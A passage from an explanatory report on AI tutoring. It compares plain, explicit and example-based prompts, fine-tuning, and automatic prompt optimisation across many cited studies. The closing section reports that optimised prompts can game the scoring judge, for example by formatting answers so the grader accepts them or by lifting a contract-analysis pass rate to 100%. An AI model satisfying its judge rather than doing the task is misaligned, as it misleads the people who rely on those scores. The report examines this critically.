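The human tutors in the transcripts scored 46% for support, 18% for challenge and 50% for avoiding too much help, about the same as the models with the plain prompt. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), the institute's announcement of the test, warns against concluding that the models outperform teachers. The annotators had looked for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so the sample contains unusually many human mistakes.

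An explicit prompt can also make a tutor slower. In the tests by Macina and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 produced about 369 tokens of hidden reasoning per message with the plain prompt and about 774 with the explicit one. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the three best performers with the explicit prompt, but both averaged more than ten seconds per reply, which a child waiting for help may find long.

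### Small models and a longer prompt

Some schools want a model that runs on their own computers, for privacy or cost. *CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026) tested 11 such models, with 4 to 120 billion weights, in July 2026. The models had to help middle-school pupils who were programming a virtual robot by dragging blocks into place. Each of the 17 scenarios contained a pupil's question and program, and six also included the pupil's earlier attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies on eight criteria, and a person reviewed the grades.

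Lane and Kageler first used a prompt with about 50 words of teaching instructions, plus a description of the assignment and the blocks. They told the model to act as a Socratic tutor and not to give answers away. After examining the weaknesses in the replies, they wrote a version of about 400 words. They added facts about the robot's sensors and movement, and told the model to acknowledge what was working before addressing errors, guide the pupil to discover the fix, and recognise progress across attempts. They also limited replies to one to three sentences of plain text.

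The longer prompt raised the overall scores of every model except Qwen3-Coder, which is specialised in writing programs and lost 1.5 percentage points. The other 10 models gained between 6.6 and 16.2 points. Tone improved most, by 18.7 points on average. Scores on the criteria specific to each type of question, such as giving a hint without the solution, rose by 17.9 points as a group. Accuracy changed little, even though Lane and Kageler had added facts to correct errors they had seen. Replies became slightly longer on average, despite the limit on sentences.

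Even with the longer prompt, the models followed some norms much better than others. All scored at least 94% for using vocabulary a pupil could understand, and most did well on tone. Scores for giving a hint without the solution ranged from 6% to 81%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored lowest, with one of 16 points. It was good at telling pupils what to do next, but it tended to do the next step for them. Lane and Kageler call this a "helpfulness compulsion" and suspect that preference training causes it. No model scored above 67% for acknowledging a pupil's earlier attempts, although the prompt asked for this and the input included the attempts.

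Size was a poor guide to how well a model followed the system prompt. Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) had the highest overall score at 89%, followed by Qwen3.5 (9 billion) at 79% and NVIDIA's Nemotron (120 billion) at 73%. Gemma 4 also kept every reply short, while Qwen3-Coder scored zero for brevity under the same instruction. A school can't assume that a model will follow even a simple, easily checked limit without testing it on the school's own prompt.

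The test is too small to support fine distinctions between models. Lane and Kageler generated one reply per scenario for each prompt, and only eight scenarios tested hints. They also wrote the longer prompt to fix faults found in these 17 scenarios, then tested it on the same 17, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new questions.

### PolyPilot and the limits of adding rules

Polygence, the tutoring company behind *TeachLM*, had built a much more ambitious prompted tutor in early 2024. PolyPilot, which ran on GPT-4, was designed to guide students through a long research project. Perczel and colleagues describe five stages: learning about the student, choosing a project, doing the background work, writing a first draft, and finishing and presenting the result. Each stage had its own prompt, and the software loaded the next prompt when it detected that a student had finished a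 stage.

The five prompts soon grew to 500 to 1,000 words each, and GPT-4 did not follow every instruction. The team then divided the stages into three to six smaller steps and cut each prompt to 200 or 300 words. This worked better, presumably because GPT-4 had fewer norms to follow at once and the software tracked the student's progress. The team also added checkpoints where a human tutor decided whether the student was ready to continue.

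Seventy-one students used PolyPilot. According to Perczel and colleagues, GPT-4 remained inconsistent even at simple things, such as varying the number and position of its questions or avoiding a "wall of text". The team tried newer models and had the software add retrieved examples of good tutoring to the prompt. By early 2025, they had concluded that prompting could not make an off-the-shelf model tutor as well as a human.

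Two of the three people who wrote this account run Polygence, which sells human tutoring, and they gave it while presenting their own fine-tuned model. They had reasons to find prompting inadequate, and they published no scores for PolyPilot that others could check. But they had spent months trying to make it work, and the faults they describe are specific. Lane and Kageler saw similar faults in small models in 2026. Polygence also set a high standard, since a tutor that handles single maths problems well can still fail to lead a student through a long project.

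Their account is good evidence about GPT-4 but weak evidence about current models. PolyPilot's growing prompts illustrate their argument that no finite list of rules can cover good teaching. But the explicit prompt in TutorMoments stated a general trade-off, and the 2026 models applied it to hundreds of situations that no one had described to them. A prompt doesn't have to describe all of good teaching if the model has already learned much of it. The uneven results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini show that a general statement isn't yet enough for every model.

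### Ready-made study modes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer a ready-made tutor, so a student or teacher doesn't have to write a prompt. OpenAI built its study mode from system instructions, but Google's Guided Learning also relies on training, because it incorporates LearnLM. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into the Gemini models, and the LearnLM team and Eedi recommend Gemini 2.5 Pro to anyone who wants to repeat their trial. Perczel and colleagues describe all three companies' modes, including Anthropic's learning mode for Claude, as products of prompting, but they could judge this only from the outside.

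In 2025, Perczel and colleagues tried the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude modes on subjects from quadratic equations to Latin and black holes. None of the three spent much time finding out what the student already knew or wanted to achieve, and all tended to offer about three options where a tutor might have asked an open question. ChatGPT and Gemini usually asked exactly one question per message, at the end, while Claude asked many. Perczel and colleagues suspected that a line in the prompt limited ChatGPT and Gemini to one question, and Eedi's prompt contains such a line. The rule keeps a tutor from overwhelming the student but doesn't help it choose which question to ask.

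These were informal trials by a competitor, and the companies have since released newer models. Perczel and colleagues' complaint that all three modes were too wordy also conflicts with the TutorBench results, where study mode's replies were often too brief to meet the long lists of criteria.

A study mode also helps only while it is on. Many students type "act like a tutor" into an ordinary chat, which gives the model less instruction than the plain prompt in TutorMoments did. Zhang and colleagues note that outsiders don't know whether chat products pass such requests to a specialised tutoring setup. In 2026, OpenAI announced reminders and default hours for teenagers, which are meant to bring more of those students into study mode.

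## What example dialogues in the prompt add

A teacher can show a model good tutoring, as well as describe it, by putting example dialogues in the prompt. A few examples are usually enough to set the length, tone and format of a model's replies. Examples are much worse at conveying when a tutor should ask, hint or explain. When researchers added examples to a prompt that already described the task, some models improved a lot and others hardly at all.

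### How a model uses examples

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in its input. Pretraining trains a model to continue text, and a text with three short, friendly replies to students will most likely continue with a fourth. Researchers have not settled how the network does this internally. *A review of in-context learning hypotheses for automated AI* finds that several partly overlapping explanations each account for some of the evidence.

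In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) altered the examples in prompts to test what a model learns from them. They scored base models, which have only been pretrained, on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 marks each reply from 1 to 10. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 on first turns with no examples, 6.95 with three questions and their answers, and 6.83 with the three answers alone, so most of the benefit came from seeing good answers.

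The match between question and answer mattered too. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the answers so that each followed the wrong question, the score fell to 5.69, below the score with no examples. When they took the answers from a different kind of task, so that the style was wrong too, it fell to 3.73. A teacher who writes example replies that don't fit what the student wrote may therefore do worse than one who writes no examples.

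Examples strongly affect style, but they don't control it precisely. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, asked three small models for stories at a requested level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, they told the model the story's measured formality and whether it was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the models could cover the whole range within five attempts. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. Those two models also overshot the requested level more visibly with examples than without them.

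### Two examples and a third student

Suppose a teacher wants a language model to tutor students on finding the area of a rectangle 6 cm long and 4 cm wide. The teacher puts two example dialogues in the prompt. In the first, a student has added up the sides and answered 20, and the tutor replies, "You've added all the sides correctly. What does that total measure?" In the second, a student writes "no idea", and the tutor replies, "That's fine. How many 1 cm squares would fit along the long side?"

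Both replies are short, open with a kind remark, ask one question and leave out the answer. A model will probably copy all four features because both examples have them.

A third student, who has tried twice, writes, "I keep getting 20. What even is area?" This student is missing a definition, and more questions are unlikely to supply it. A good tutor would probably explain that area is the amount of surface inside the shape, counted in squares, and then let the student try again. A model that follows the examples closely might instead write, "Great question! What do you think area means?" This reply has the right length and tone, but it asks the student for the very definition they are missing.

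The two examples fit several rules. The teacher may have meant "always ask a question", "ask until the student has failed twice" or "ask unless the student needs a definition". All three rules produce the same replies to the first two students and differ only on the third. A strong model may still choose well, but it would be relying on what it learned about teaching in training rather than on the examples.

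A third example, in which the tutor explains, would show the model that explaining is sometimes right, but not whether the reason was the second failure, the student's frustration or the missing definition. To show which reason mattered, the teacher would need pairs of examples that differ in only one respect. Four yes-or-no facts about a student (has tried, is right, wants an explanation, is losing patience) give 16 combinations, and two examples cover at most two of them. A written rule such as "explain any term the student doesn't know, then let them try again" covers every relevant combination.

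Example dialogues convey norms of style more easily than they convey conditional rules. An encouraging tone is right in nearly every situation, so any example can demonstrate it. Scarlatos and colleagues found a similar limitation when simulating students, as an example dialogue barely helped GPT-4.1 reproduce real students' errors.

### The claim that alignment is mostly style

In 2023, it seemed possible that a few examples in the prompt could replace much of the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared Llama-2-7b with its fine-tuned chat version. They had the chat model answer 1,000 requests, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token of the replies at that position. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the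 time. The models differed mostly on stylistic tokens, such as "Thank", "However" and the start of "Remember", and they differed more often early in a reply.

Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment training (supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences) mainly teaches a model to respond in the style of an assistant, while its knowledge comes from pretraining. They gave base models a system prompt and three examples rewritten in a friendly, well-organised style. On their own test, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat the fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b.

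This may not be true of tutoring, so a few good dialogues may not be all a tutor needs. A small share of the tokens can decide what a tutor does. In a 40-token reply, 7.8% is about three tokens, and the first word or two can determine which teaching move the tutor makes. If a reply to the third student begins "Area is", the model will almost certainly explain, and if it begins "What do", it will ask. A count of changed tokens would make that look like a minor difference.

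Zhao and colleagues tested the same three examples on more models and found that prompting with them usually fell short of fine-tuning. With the examples, the base version of Llama-3-70B scored 7.71 on first turns, against 8.96 for the fine-tuned version. The gap was much wider on second turns, where the base version scored 5.09 and the fine-tuned version 8.51. GPT-4 showed the same pattern, with the base version scoring 5.04 on second turns, against 9.03 for the March 2023 release.

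One cause was that each example contained only one question and answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, but its fine-tuned version scored 7.73. They also compared the two methods using the same question-answer pairs, between 3 and 4,000 of them, as either examples in the prompt or training data. With high-quality pairs, the two methods were almost equal on first turns. On second turns, fine-tuning was clearly better, and the prompted model did worse than it had with no examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the style of the examples.

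Later work supports parts of both positions. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found that the performance of fine-tuned models correlates with that of their base models prompted with examples, which fits the view that fine-tuning mostly draws on existing abilities. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* found that examples worked better than fine-tuning on knowledge and tool-use tasks but were limited in multi-turn dialogue and instruction following, both of which tutoring depends on heavily. Dickson (2025), in *LLM in-context learning (ICL) is learning, but not how you think*, reports on a study by Microsoft and the University of York which found that in-context learning is real but brittle.

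Most of this evidence concerns base models, whereas a school would use a model already fine-tuned for conversation, which doesn't need examples to handle a second turn. The results are still a reason to use whole dialogues as examples instead of single replies, because a tutor's second and third messages matter as much as its first.

### Matching a learner's level of language

Researchers have measured the effect of examples most carefully for one norm of style, language difficulty. A CEFR level is a step on the European scale of language proficiency, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (mastery). In *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning for English conversation practice. They modelled their prompts on a 2024 short-story experiment that tested each part of such a prompt in turn.

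In that earlier experiment, a scoring program rated each story from 1 (A1) to 6 (C2). The error was the square of the difference between this rating and the requested level, so a story that missed by one level had an error of 1. The table gives the average error for each prompt.

| Prompt | Tokens | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No level | 109 | 3.66 | 3.23 | 3.89 |
| Name of the level | 132 | 0.57 | 2.76 | 1.68 |
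| Description of the level | 211 | 0.39 | 1.84 | 1.20 |
| The same, plus one example text | 458 | 0.39 | 2.05 | 1.30 |
| Description of all six levels | 609 | 0.34 | 1.67 | 1.31 |
| The same, plus an example of the requested level | 935 | 0.28 | 1.53 | 1.19 |
| The same, plus examples of all six levels | 2,206 | 0.30 | 1.86 | 1.58 |

Naming the level removed most of GPT-4's error, because the model had already learned the scale, and examples added little. One example made no difference to GPT-4 when the prompt described only the requested level. When the prompt described all six levels, one example reduced the error from 0.34 to 0.28, a small improvement compared with the uncertainty of about 0.03 in each figure. Examples of all six levels more than doubled the prompt's length and made both small models worse.

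Fine-tuning helped the small models much more. Training on 2,000 stories written by GPT-4 reduced Llama-2-7b's error to 0.81, and further RL reduced it to 0.39, equal to GPT-4's error with the prompt used to write those stories. All of these models are now old, but *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models* (Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin, April 2026) still found small models weak at this task. It tested seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that defined the requested level but gave no examples. Llama3-8B missed by an average of 2.4 levels before fine-tuning and 1.2 after it. The classifier that assigned the levels was right only 66% of the time, so some of the remaining error may be the classifier's.

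Xu and colleagues worked with dialogues instead of stories. Their system plays a character in a textbook conversation with a Chinese school pupil. In each reply, it must respond naturally and carry out a set task, such as asking whether the pupil can ride a bike. The researchers gave Qwen-plus, a commercial Alibaba model, a prompt with examples. They also fine-tuned two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on about 100,000 replies that Qwen-plus wrote at the six levels.

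The prompted and fine-tuned models controlled difficulty about equally well. On a scale from 0 to 1, built from features such as sentence structure and the share of simple words, the prompted model's replies averaged 0.22 at A1 and 0.69 at C2, compared with 0.21 and 0.68 for the fine-tuned Qwen model. Neither model distinguished much between A1 and A2. The models differed more in how often their replies served their purpose. A model judge accepted 90.8% of the prompted model's replies overall and 79.0% at C2, compared with 96.6% and 95.4% for the fine-tuned Qwen model.

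The example-based prompt therefore conveyed the style but made the model less reliable at the task, especially at the highest level. The prompted model was also a different model from the fine-tuned ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the method. Xu and colleagues didn't test a prompt without examples, so their results don't show how much the examples contributed.

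Xu and colleagues got finer control by training models on measurable features, such as sentence length and the share of simple words, instead of level names. The models learned to match the values given in the prompt. The best version covered a range from 0.07 to 0.88, and its replies at any one setting varied only about half as much as those of the model trained on CEFR levels. A teacher can still adjust such a model through the prompt, but only because it has had this training.

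Beginners are the hardest case. In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) ran a study with university students of Japanese and concluded that prompting alone failed to produce suitable language for them. Keeping the language at the right level throughout a long dialogue raises further problems, related to the way prompts lose their effect in long conversations.

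### Recognising a teaching move

Examples can do more when a category is hard to define. Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025), in *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, had six leading models of December 2025 label what teachers were doing in transcripts of maths lessons. The prompts came from the manual that human coders used. One version contained definitions but no examples. Others added one example of each move, three of each, or every example in the manual (3 to 13 per move).

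When the prompt included all the examples, Claude Opus 4.5's agreement with the expert labels rose from a kappa of 0.48 to 0.58, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.57. GPT-5's rose only from 0.47 to 0.49, though it had reached 0.51 with three examples per move, and OpenAI's o3 fell from 0.46 to 0.45. A single example of each move made little difference to most of the models. Agreement among the trained human coders was above 0.90.

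The average conceals large differences between moves. These are the kappa values for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Teaching move | No examples | Three per move | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping everyone together | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Getting students to respond to each other's ideas | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Restating what a student said | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Rephrasing a student's idea | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
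| Pressing for accuracy | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Pressing for reasoning | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

"Keeping everyone together" covers many different remarks, so its definition alone gave the model little guidance. A wide range of examples helped a great deal. Examples helped much less with "pressing for reasoning". Even with all of them, Claude Opus 4.5 applied this category too broadly. It found 98% of the real cases, but only 24% of the remarks it put in the category belonged there.

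This test measures whether a model can recognize teaching moves, while a tutor has to choose a move and carry it out, so a model could label moves poorly and still tutor well. But a teacher who writes "press for reasoning" in a prompt relies on the model to understand the term as teachers do, and these results suggest that in late 2025 the leading models often did not.

### Choosing, retrieving and paying for examples

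Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit of more examples levelled off after 10 to 30, and that adding one to three carefully chosen examples worked better than adding many at random. They tried candidates and kept those that raised the MT-Bench score. A school could do the same with its own test conversations, provided it kept others back for the final check. For a conditional rule, the most useful additions are probably the contrasting pairs described above, because another example of the same teaching move mostly repeats the style.

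Software can also tailor the examples to each student by searching past dialogues or questions for those most similar to the current one and inserting them into the prompt. Polygence tried this with PolyPilot and still judged its tutoring inadequate. One likely weakness is that a search by wording tends to match the topic rather than the teaching situation. For a student who is stuck on fractions, it may retrieve a dialogue with a student who made a careless slip and needed different help.

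Duan, Woodhead and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues*, tested retrieval on a narrower task relevant to tutors, judging how hard a question is. For each new question from Eedi's platform, they gave GPT-5.4 the four most similar questions and asked it to estimate the difficulty. Its estimates had an average squared error of 0.548. Averaging the difficulties of the four most similar questions reduced the error to 0.445, and a small network trained on top of Qwen3.5-4B, whose own weights stayed fixed, reduced it to 0.382.

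GPT-5.4's estimates did correlate better with the true difficulties than the simple average did (0.36 against 0.27), so it was better at telling harder questions from easier ones but worse at putting them on the right scale. On data from Khan Academy, its error was again higher than the simple average's, and the correlations were about equal. GPT-5.4 had to infer the scale from four questions, while the trained network had learned it from a large part of the question bank.

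A tutor that misjudges difficulty may set the wrong next task. In a preliminary analysis, Duan and colleagues had GPT-5.4, this time without retrieved examples, write the next task at 2,994 points in real tutoring dialogues. Using a model of their own, they estimated that GPT-5.4's tasks were harder on average than those of 20 of the 21 human tutors they compared it with. Students who received easier tasks relative to their ability were more likely to get a later question right, although this doesn't prove that the easier tasks were the cause.

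Retrieval also makes a prompt more expensive. As Lin and colleagues point out, a server can store and reuse its work on a fixed set of examples, but must process retrieved ones afresh. If a prompt contains ten example dialogues of 400 tokens each, and 30 students send 20 messages each, the examples add 2.4 million input tokens. At OpenAI's November 2026 prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, they cost about $1 if they stay the same and the server reuses its work on them, but $19.20 if the software retrieves a new set for every message. Retrieving once per student would cost about $2, but the examples could then reflect only information about the student from before the conversation began.

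## Searching automatically for a better prompt

Prompt optimisation automatically searches for a better system prompt without changing the model's weights. A program tries a prompt, scores the results, has a language model rewrite the prompt, and repeats. This addresses a practical complaint that Macina and colleagues made when they introduced MathTutorBench, that hand-written tutoring prompts are tedious to write, sensitive to small changes and difficult to test.

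Prompt optimisation has also produced the strongest published case for prompting alone. In *LLMs Are Already Good Tutors* (May 2026), Lee, Shin and colleagues reported that 12 search methods all produced better maths tutors than the best RL-trained one. Their figures support only the weaker conclusion that a search can bring a small model close to an RL-trained tutor on a combined score. The result varies a lot from one search to the next, and the prompted tutor gives away more answers.

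### How the search works

*Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) describes most search methods as repeating three operations. They propose a change to the prompt based on how the model behaved with it, apply the change, and decide whether to keep the new version. In the tutoring study, one round of the best-scoring method, ParetoGrad, works like this:

1. The program starts with five system prompts.
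2. With each prompt, the tutor model discusses maths problems with a simulated student for up to five turns.
3. After each dialogue, the student attempts the problem eight more times. A model judge checks whether the tutor leaked the answer and rates how helpful it was.
4. A stronger model, GPT-4o, rewrites prompts to fix their weaknesses, and the program selects five prompts for the next round.

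The score for a dialogue is

R_total = (R_sol + R_leak + R_help) / 3,

where R_sol is the share of the eight attempts that are correct, R_leak is 1 if the tutor leaked nothing and 0 if it leaked, and R_help is the helpfulness rating, from 0 to 1. Averaged over many dialogues, R_leak is 1 minus the leakage rate.

ParetoGrad favours prompts for which no other prompt is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. It doesn't select prompts by R_total alone. Here is an invented example.

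| | Solving | No leak | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Prompt B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Prompt C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

B beats C on every measure, so the program drops C first. It keeps A despite its lower average because A is better than B at getting the student to solve the problem. A scores worst on leaks, so GPT-4o receives criticism of the dialogues where A leaked and revises the prompt to prevent that. The program also combines parts of the remaining prompts and tries variations on them.

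The criticism step comes from *TextGrad* (2024), which has a language model comment on an output and passes the comments back to the text that produced it. The name compares these comments to gradients, the numerical corrections applied to a model's weights in training. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) reports a result that gives a reason to doubt the comparison. On a logic task called Web of Lies, performance improved even though the search had added incorrect instructions to the prompt, so a better score doesn't prove that the criticism was right.

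The best-known evidence that such searches can compete with RL comes from outside tutoring. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a model study its own attempts, along with written feedback, and draw general lessons for the prompt. On six tasks, including mathematics and answering questions from several documents, their method beat RL by 6% on average with Qwen3 8B and needed up to 35 times fewer trial runs. The method expanded one prompt from a single line asking for a search query into long instructions, with examples, on finding what the first search had missed. Agrawal and colleagues note that people's written comments can also serve as feedback, so a school could use teachers' notes on sample dialogues.

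Lee, Shin and colleagues adapted seven published methods to tutoring, including GEPA and TextGrad, and added five of their own, including ParetoGrad. Most of the methods rewrite instructions. MIPROv2, one of the published methods, also searches over combinations of instructions and examples (*Explore More, Validate Less*, 2026).

### The comparison with RL-trained tutors

The searches used 100 maths problems of medium to high difficulty. The tutor was either Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-8B, running on a single consumer graphics card. Qwen3-8B ran in thinking mode, writing hidden reasoning before each reply. Llama-3.1-8B played the student, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

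The RL results came from *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, an earlier study in which Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on simulated dialogues about 10,000 problems. The table compares their best tutor with ParetoGrad's best run and with the best prompt for Qwen2.5-7B, which came from a method called CondBridge.

| | Best RL tutor (thinking) | ParetoGrad (thinking) | CondBridge (no thinking) |
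|---|---|---|---|
| R_sol | 0.294 | 0.563 | 0.198 |
| Leakage rate | 0.172 | 0.252 | 0.204 |
| Helpfulness | 0.776 | 0.845 | 0.848 |
| R_total | 0.633 | 0.719 | 0.614 |

Without thinking mode, even the best prompt scored below the best RL tutor. ParetoGrad's lead comes mostly from R_sol, which is measured differently for the two methods. For RL it is the gain in solve rate, while for ParetoGrad it is the solve rate after the dialogue, which also includes problems the student could already solve. The difference is mentioned in a footnote in the paper but not accounted for in the headline comparison.

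Correcting for this requires the solve rate before the dialogue, which can be calculated from the paper's appendix for the runs without thinking. ParetoGrad's run had a gain of 0.394, a leakage rate of 0.492, a helpfulness of 0.849 and an R_total of 0.594. Its solve rate after the dialogue was therefore 3 × 0.594 − (1 − 0.492) − 0.849 = 0.425, and the rate before it was 0.425 − 0.394, or about 0.03. The figures for CondBridge, GEPA and TextGrad give the same result. If the RL tutor's student also started at 0.03, the correction is small.

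That student's starting solve rate was probably much higher. Lee, Bae and colleagues chose their problems with the same filter and student model as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, whose student solved 22% to 25% of the problems before tutoring. The table shows how the starting rate affects the comparison.

| Assumed solve rate before the RL tutor's dialogues | RL tutor's R_total | ParetoGrad's lead |
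|---|---|---|
| None added (as published) | 0.633 | 0.086 |
| 0.03 | 0.643 | 0.076 |
| 0.22 | 0.706 | 0.013 |
| 0.25 | 0.716 | 0.003 |

The lead almost disappears with the higher starting rates. It is unclear why the student in the prompt study started at only 3%, since Lee, Shin and colleagues used the same student model and difficulty range.

The same mismatch affects the comparison with large models. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a hand-written prompt, scored 0.700 using the gain. It would overtake ParetoGrad if its student had solved more than about 6% of the problems beforehand.

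Helpfulness may not be comparable either. The judge in the RL study accepted or rejected each dialogue, while the prompt study describes a score between 0 and 1. A mediocre dialogue would count as 0 in the RL study but might get 0.6 in the prompt study. ParetoGrad's advantage in helpfulness adds 0.023 to its R_total, which is more than its entire remaining lead with a starting rate of 0.22. The RL study also allowed up to 16 turns per dialogue instead of 5, so its tutors had more time to help but also more chances to leak.

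### The best of five runs

The published table shows each search method's results from whichever of five conditions suited it best. One condition used Qwen2.5-7B without thinking. The other four used Qwen3-8B with thinking, and differed in whether the search started from a general or a more pedagogical prompt and whether it also rewarded the quality of the hidden reasoning. Each of the 12 methods did best in a thinking condition, with an average R_total of 0.69.

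Across all four thinking conditions, however, the 12 methods averaged 0.53, so the three conditions missing from each method's row must have averaged less than 0.5. The four RL tutors with thinking scored between 0.604 and 0.633, even before correction for the starting rate. A school that ran one search with Qwen3-8B would probably have got a worse tutor, by this measure, than any of those four. Running several searches and keeping the best prompt would still be cheap, but the school would then need fresh problems to measure how good that prompt was.

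Lee, Shin and colleagues ran each search only once per condition, so nobody knows how much of a good result was luck. Each no-thinking run produced 500 labelled dialogues, so a measured leakage rate of 25% is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way, not counting variation between searches. The gaps between ParetoGrad (0.719), the published method EvoPrompt (0.711) and MIPROv2 (0.707) are too small to show that one is better than another.

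### What the search itself added

According to the paper, a tutor with an unoptimised prompt scores 0.333. Its row in the table has a gain of 0.120, a leakage rate of 0.300 and a helpfulness of 0.180. One of the RL tutors has exactly the same figures, which is very unlikely if it was really trained.

The explanation seems to be a labelling error. Lee, Bae and colleagues listed this tutor under the heading for RL-trained models, but they gave its reward as "None" and called it a baseline. Its figures also nearly match the gain of 0.113 and leakage rate of 0.293 that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B before training. The tutor is almost certainly that untrained model, which Lee, Bae and colleagues listed both as an RL tutor and as the unoptimised baseline.

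The study therefore has no result for Qwen3-8B with thinking and an unoptimised prompt. The rise from 0.333 to 0.719 combines the effects of a newer model, thinking mode and the search, and the data can't separate them.

Results for Qwen2.5-7B alone are more informative. CondBridge raised its R_total from 0.333 to 0.614, but about four fifths of that increase came from helpfulness, the score whose scale may have changed. Leakage fell from 30% to 20%, and the gain rose from 0.120 to 0.167. ParetoGrad raised the gain much further, to 0.394, which Lee, Shin and colleagues cite as evidence that a search can beat RL at helping students solve problems. However, it also raised leakage to 49% of dialogues.

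RL has done better on the same model. One version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had a gain of 0.291 and a leakage rate of 15%, beating CondBridge on both measures. This comparison is also imperfect, because their dialogues were longer and they used a different judge. They said a training run cost about $400. Searching is cheaper and requires less expertise, but a small company could afford either.

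### Leaks, hints and explanations

Under R_total, better solving can make up for a leak. A leak lowers the score by a third of a point, but R_sol adds that third back if the leak takes the student from never solving the problem to always solving it. A school that regards "do not state the answer" as a hard limit would not accept that trade-off. In a class of 30, ParetoGrad's best tutor would leak the answer to seven or eight students, and the best RL tutor to about five.

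Neither tutor is good enough for a hard limit on leaks, and a larger model may help more than a search. With only a hand-written prompt, GPT-5.2, Claude 4 Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2 all leaked less than either tutor. Lee, Bae and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, which Lee, Shin and colleagues left out of their table. It leaked in 39% of dialogues with a general prompt and 40% with a pedagogical one.

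The two kinds of tutor also seem to teach differently. Both studies used a language model to label the tutors' sentences with the same 82 categories. Hints made up 9% to 11% of the RL tutors' sentences, but 0.5% to 1.4% of the sentences from tutors using two of the searched prompts. Tutors using the searched prompts gave information in 23% to 31% of their sentences, compared with 8% to 9% for the RL tutors.

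These gaps are large, but Lee, Shin and colleagues warn against comparing the rates directly. GPT-5-mini labelled the RL tutors and GPT-4o-mini labelled the others, and GPT-4o-mini may simply have labelled many hints as information. In one dialogue, ParetoGrad's tutor let R stand for the number of red marbles and asked the student to write three relationships as equations, which could reasonably count as a hint or as information.

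Comparisons within the prompt study avoid this problem because the same model did all the labelling. In dialogues from high-scoring prompts, one explanation tended to follow another, while in those from low-scoring prompts, one open question more often followed another. This fits the earlier example of the student who needed a definition of area. Even with the better prompts, though, the most successful dialogues had fewer step-by-step instructions in the first turn, and more open questions, than the least successful ones.

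A search can also add unintended habits. CondBridge's original prompt for Qwen2.5-7B contained no stock praise, but one rewrite added an instruction to end replies with a line such as "Keep up the good work!" The instruction stayed in the final version, and praise rose to 10% of sentences, more than in any other run. A teacher reading the prompt could find and delete that line, but some changes are harder to trace. When the search also rewarded hidden reasoning, MIPROv2's tutor praised students much more and did less mathematics with them, yet its R_total remained among the highest.

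### Whether the gains carry over

Across the 12 methods, the correlation between R_total and the MathTutorBench score was 0.01. If R_total measured good tutoring in general, the prompts that scored highest on it should also do well on other tests. ParetoGrad came first on R_total but ninth on MathTutorBench, while a method called ACE came last on R_total and near the top on MathTutorBench. With only 12 methods, all with similar totals, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. The two scores may still be related, but this result gives a school no reason to choose ParetoGrad over the others.

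The searches did help on MathTutorBench overall. With thinking mode off, the searched prompts averaged 6.92, compared with 6.21 for the unoptimised prompt. On OpenLearnLM, a broader test of educational knowledge and skills, they averaged 7.86, compared with 7.72. Turning thinking mode on raised the searched prompts' average to 7.79 on MathTutorBench but lowered it to 7.42 on OpenLearnLM.

Other studies help to explain why a gain may not transfer. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a set of maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to write only the final answer in the expected format, which turned near misses into exact matches. Much of the gain came from putting answers in a form the scoring program would accept.

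A search for a better tutoring prompt likewise selects for whatever its judge will accept. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that changing prompts, like changing weights, can lead to exploitation of the judge. It cites a test on contract analysis in which exploiting a model judge raised the pass rate from 68.1% to 100%. A tutor can therefore end up satisfying the judge instead of helping the student even if its weights don't change.

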